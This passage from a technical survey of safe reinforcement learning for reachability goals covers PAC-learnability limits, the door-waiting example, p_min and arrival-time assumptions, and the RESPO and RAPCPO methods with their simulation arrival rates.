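|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 18.3 million |
| 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 114 million |
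| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 457 million |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 45.7 billion |

The amount of data required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². With a fixed dataset, the guarantee allows a loss that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), until it allows a loss of any size.

Even a slack of 0.1 can be too large. At γ = 0.99, route A is worth only 0.034 less than route B, so the guarantee would still allow the switch. The slack must be smaller than this difference in value to rule the switch out. The data requirement for this is lowest at a γ of about 0.994, where it is still nearly 1.4 billion observations of every pair.

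Testing the two routes directly would require far less data. If route A succeeded in 80% of its runs, 185 runs of each route would show with 95% confidence that route B arrives more often. The SPIBB theorem needs more data partly because it covers every policy the algorithm might return. The direct test also requires knowing that every run has either succeeded or failed by step 20.

### A door that may never open

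Suppose a robot is waiting at a closed door with the target behind it. At each step, the door opens with probability p. If p is 0, the robot never arrives. If p is positive, however small, a robot that keeps waiting arrives with probability 1, because the probability (1 − p)ⁿ that the door is still closed after n steps shrinks to 0. An arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can therefore change the reachability probability from 0 to 1.

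No fixed amount of data can distinguish these two cases for every p. If p is one in a million, the door has a 37% chance of staying closed for a million steps. For any longer record, a smaller p would give the door the same chance of staying closed throughout.

This can leave an algorithm stuck with a useless baseline. Suppose the baseline waits at the door, and a detour is known to reach the target at step 10 with probability 0.9. The detour is much better than waiting if p is 0 and worse if p is positive. While the door stays closed, the algorithm cannot establish from the data that switching would improve the reachability probability, so if it must guarantee an improvement, it would have to keep waiting, perhaps forever.

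With a discounted goal or a deadline, it takes little data to tell whether waiting or the detour is better. After 1,000 steps without an opening, p is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. At γ = 0.95, waiting is then worth at most 0.06, while the detour is worth 0.54. With a deadline of 100 steps, waiting succeeds in at most 26% of runs, while the detour succeeds in 90%. Both goals are easier to learn because they give little or no credit for arriving far in the future.

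### The impossibility theorem

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) formalize this difficulty as a theorem. In their example, a robot has two actions. One leads to the target with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. In each environment, the best policy always takes the action that leads to the target, and reaches it with probability 1.

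1. After N tries, the probability that the robot has never left its starting state is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. If it has never left, the data look the same in both environments. Any rule for choosing a policy then has at least a 50% chance of failing in one of them.
3. The total probability of failure in that environment is therefore at least ½ · (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping it below δ requires

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

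With δ = 0.05, this is 230 tries for p = 0.01 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The number grows without limit as p approaches 0, so if p is unknown, an algorithm cannot determine when it has enough data.

The theorem concerns goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay upright". A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that can be calculated in advance from the size of the environment and the required accuracy and confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run has achieved it, so "reach the goal within 100 steps" is PAC-learnable but "eventually reach the goal" is not.

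The objective "never enter an unsafe state" is also not learnable if runs have no time limit. This helps explain why several safe-set methods described earlier require knowledge of which transitions are possible, or of a minimum probability for every possible transition.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive half of this result to a broader class of goals. Roughly, a goal is computably continuous if an algorithm can calculate how many steps of a run are enough to determine its score to any chosen accuracy. Discounted return meets this definition because rewards after step k can change it by only a known amount, which shrinks as k grows. The goal of eventually reaching a target does not, because a run that hasn't reached it after a million steps may still do so.

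The effect also appears in experiments. Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms for LTL goals on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to reliably find a nearly optimal policy.

### Knowing the smallest probability or the possible transitions

The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, assume instead that the operator knows a lower bound, p_min, on every positive transition probability. If an action can leave a group of states, it does so with probability at least p_min on each try. The algorithm can rule out an exit, with error probability δ, after

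n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tries without one. If p_min is 0.01, 299 steps in front of a closed door are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it will never open.

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the target from each state. It starts with Hoeffding lower bounds on the transition probabilities. These add up to less than 1, so it assumes that the remaining probability leads to certain failure for the lower bound and to certain success for the upper bound. Suppose an action led to a dead end in four of five tries. With a 10% error probability for each estimate, the lower bound on the probability of hitting the dead end is 0.32, so the upper bound on reaching the target with that action falls to 0.68.

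These updates alone cannot lower the upper bound at the closed door. Waiting there leads back to the same state, so its upper bound is computed from itself and stays at its starting value of 1. The same thing happens in any end component, a group of states where the robot can circulate forever. Once the algorithm has enough tries to rule out an exit, it lowers the upper bounds in that group to 0.

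A variant of the algorithm is also given the number of possible next states for each action. Once it has observed them all, it no longer needs statistics to rule out an exit. Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 benchmark problems, five of them games with two opposing players. With the extra information, the gap between the bounds at the initial state was below 0.1 on all 16. With only p_min, it was below 0.1 on six, and on five it was still 1, so the bounds were uninformative. The intervals are valid with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the algorithm stops, but their width after a given time is not guaranteed.

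The value of p_min also gives little information about how long a good policy takes to reach the target. Suppose a robot must succeed at ten steps in a row to reach its target. Each step succeeds with probability 0.1, and any failure sends the robot back to the start. The smallest transition probability is 0.1, and the robot eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but this takes about 11 billion steps on average.

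Knowing which transitions are possible doesn't limit how long it can take to reach the target either. An operator may know that a door can open, but not how long it will take. An early algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) required full knowledge of the possible transitions, and Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee also depends on how long the system takes to settle into a steady state.

### Knowing how long arrival takes

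*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) instead uses a bound on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps a good policy takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that get there. This bound allows "eventually" to be replaced with a deadline. If successful runs take L steps on average, Markov's inequality shows that at most a fraction L/H of them take more than H steps. With L = 20, at most 5% of successful runs take more than 400 steps.

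Svoboda and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets the PAC standard when it has this information, and their lower bounds show that the information is necessary. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the approach to games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. The number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the distance bound, and the required accuracy and confidence. The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the operator says that arrival takes 20 steps on average, but the only way in is a door that opens once in a million steps, the algorithm may treat the target as unreachable.

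An operator can also choose a deadline that suits the task. With a deadline of 20 steps, route A scores 0.8 and route B scores 1, so route B is better by 0.2. In bounds like SPIBB's, a deadline of H steps plays much the same role as 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95. If the bound holds with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), ruling out a switch to route A would take about 4.6 million observations per pair, instead of the 1.4 billion needed with the best γ. However, a deadline of 10 steps would give route B a score of 0. The policy may also have to depend on the time left, since a risky shortcut can be worthwhile when little time remains. Asadi and colleagues handle this by treating every combination of state and step as a separate state.

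### Optimal policies at an unknown time

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* avoids the need for prior knowledge by giving up the finite-data guarantee. Its algorithm works in stages. Stage k uses 1/2ᵏ as a guessed lower bound on the smallest transition probability, and sets both the permitted loss and the error probability to 1/2ᵏ.

The guess eventually falls below the true minimum, and the PAC guarantee becomes valid. The algorithm considers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so the gap between the best policy and the next best is positive, and the permitted loss eventually becomes smaller than this gap. From then on, any policy within the permitted loss is optimal. The error probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore returns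 only optimal policies after some finite stage.

That stage depends on the unknown environment, so an operator who stops the algorithm can't know whether the algorithm has already passed it. The general lower bound on the gap between policies is too small to help in practice. For 25 states, 4 actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻²⁷⁵, which the permitted loss reaches only in stage 915. Each stage also requires impractically many runs. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the proof allows for a chance of only 10⁻⁷⁰ that a run in stage 4 contains the rarest transition.

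The algorithm still worked well in experiments with far fewer runs. On nine benchmarks with ten trials each, the policies reached their final success rate at a median of stage 2. On one of these benchmarks, the bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found a good policy long before it could prove that the policy was good.

### Targets with no way back

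Reaching some targets is irreversible. A lander may be unable to take off again after touching down, and a rover may have to drive into a crater that it can't climb out of. The exploration methods of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Turchetta and colleagues require the robot to be able to return, so they treat such a target like a trap. If a policy reaches an irreversible target with probability 0.9, the robot can return afterward in at most 10% of runs. Requiring a 98% chance of being able to return afterward would limit the probability of reaching the target to 2%.

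One solution is to require that the robot always be able to reach either the target or its starting point. This lets the robot land at the target but still rules out dead ends. It doesn't make the robot go to the target, though, because staying at the starting point also satisfies the condition.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) drops the return requirement and ends each run when it reaches either a target or a forbidden state. The probability of reaching a forbidden state before the target must not exceed a chosen limit, which corresponds to ε. With high confidence, the paper's algorithm also stays within this limit during learning.

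Mazumdar and colleagues assume that every run ends within a known maximum time, whatever the policy. Under this assumption, a safety guarantee also guarantees arrival. Every run ends at either a target or a forbidden state, so if at most 5% reach a forbidden state, at least 95% reach a target. But the assumption excludes the closed door and a robot that stands still. A battery limit would end every run, but the guarantee would then ensure arrival only if an empty battery counted as a forbidden state.

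### Estimating the probability of a future violation

"Reachability" can also refer to reaching states that the system should avoid. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm called RESPO, which learns the probability φ(s) that the current policy will ever violate a constraint after starting in state s. This probability satisfies

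φ(s) = max( 1(s is unsafe), E[ φ(s′) ] )

where s′ is the next state. Let φ*(s) be the corresponding probability under the safest policy. RESPO gives the reward a weight of 1 − φ*(s) and the discounted cost of violations a weight of φ*(s). In states where a violation is avoidable, it maximises reward subject to having no violations. In states where a violation is certain, it minimises the damage. For deterministic environments, Ganai and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy returns to a state from which it can stay safe forever, whenever this is possible.

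RESPO has no such guarantee about a target. A robot that stands still in a safe place has φ = 0, so only the reward encourages it to move. The main convergence theorem shows that the algorithm approaches a locally optimal policy with probability 1. "Locally optimal" means that no small change would improve the policy, although a very different one might be better. Like the result about stages, this theorem doesn't guarantee how good the policy is after a given amount of data.

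### Certificates for reach-avoid goals

Pan and colleagues make arrival an explicit requirement. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, tries to minimise a cost such as energy use while keeping the reach-avoid probability above a chosen threshold. It uses a function V that satisfies

V(x) = max( h(x), min( g(x), γ · E[ V(x′) ] ) )

Here x is the current state and x′ the next one. For a positive constant M, h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere. The function g is −M in target states and positive elsewhere, and it can vary with the state to give the algorithm more to learn from. If V(x) is negative, the theorem guarantees that

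reach-avoid probability from x ≥ −V(x)/M

The right-hand side is a reach-avoid probability certificate, a lower bound on the true probability. To see why the theorem holds, let W(x) = max(−V(x)/M, 0).

1. W is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states.
2. In any other state where W is positive, the equation reduces to V(x) = γ · E[V(x′)]. W(x) is therefore at most γ times the average of W over the possible next states.
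3. Repeating this step until the run ends shows that W(x) is at most the average of γᵀ, where T is the arrival step and runs that fail count as 0.
4. Since γᵀ is never more than 1, this average is at most the reach-avoid probability.

The certificate is valid but has the same problem as in the example of the two routes. At γ = 0.95, it is 0.72 for route A and 0.36 for route B. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept route A and reject route B, even though route B always reaches the target. The certificate is also lower if failures are unsafe rather than just unsuccessful. If an action reaches the target with probability 0.8 and an unsafe state with probability 0.2, its certificate is 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.57.

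RAPCPO therefore divides the certificate by an estimate of E[γᵀ | arrival], which it learns from successful runs. For the two routes, the exact factors are 0.90 and 0.36, and dividing by them gives the true probabilities, 0.8 and 1. But Pan and colleagues point out that the corrected figure is no longer a certificate. If the true probability is 0.4 and the algorithm estimates the factor as 0.3 instead of 0.6, the corrected figure is 0.8.

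The original certificate also requires solving the equation exactly, whereas RAPCPO approximates the solution with a neural network. The theorem has no confidence error δ because it doesn't cover errors from limited data. A separate theorem shows that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, but only in environments with finitely many states and only for the substitute problem that uses the corrected figure. Neither theorem provides a guarantee for a policy trained on a given amount of data.

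### Arrival rates in simulation

The researchers tested RAPCPO on simulated navigation, flight, pendulum and walking tasks, with a threshold of 0.5. On the walking tasks, random noise disturbed the robots' actions. The researchers set γ to 0.999 for the reach-avoid function, so that a route that always reaches the target could take up to 692 steps and still pass the threshold without correction. At γ = 0.95, the limit would be 13 steps.

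With the same amount of training, RAPCPO reached the target in 78.5% of runs on the navigation task and 88.7% on the flight task. RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for deterministic environments, reached it in 62.3% and 74.0% of runs, respectively. Another experiment compared the new equation with an older one that gives the algorithm no signal until it reaches the target. Both versions corrected for discounting.

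| Task | Arrival rate, older equation | Arrival rate, new equation |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1% | 87.6% |
| Half-cheetah | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopper | 32.2% | 94.3% |

With the threshold set to 0, the hopping robot stood almost still, so its costs were low but it rarely reached the target. Thresholds between 0.1 and 0.7 led to high arrival rates at moderate cost. Between 0.8 and 1, costs rose sharply and the arrival rate hardly improved.

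An operator could still get a finite-data guarantee by testing the finished policy on new runs with a deadline. If 94 of 100 independent runs reached the target safely in time, the operator could use Hoeffding's inequality to conclude with 95% confidence that the policy does so with probability at least 0.81. This test needs no assumption about the smallest transition probability or the average arrival time, but the operator needs a safe way to run the policy, such as an accurate simulator.
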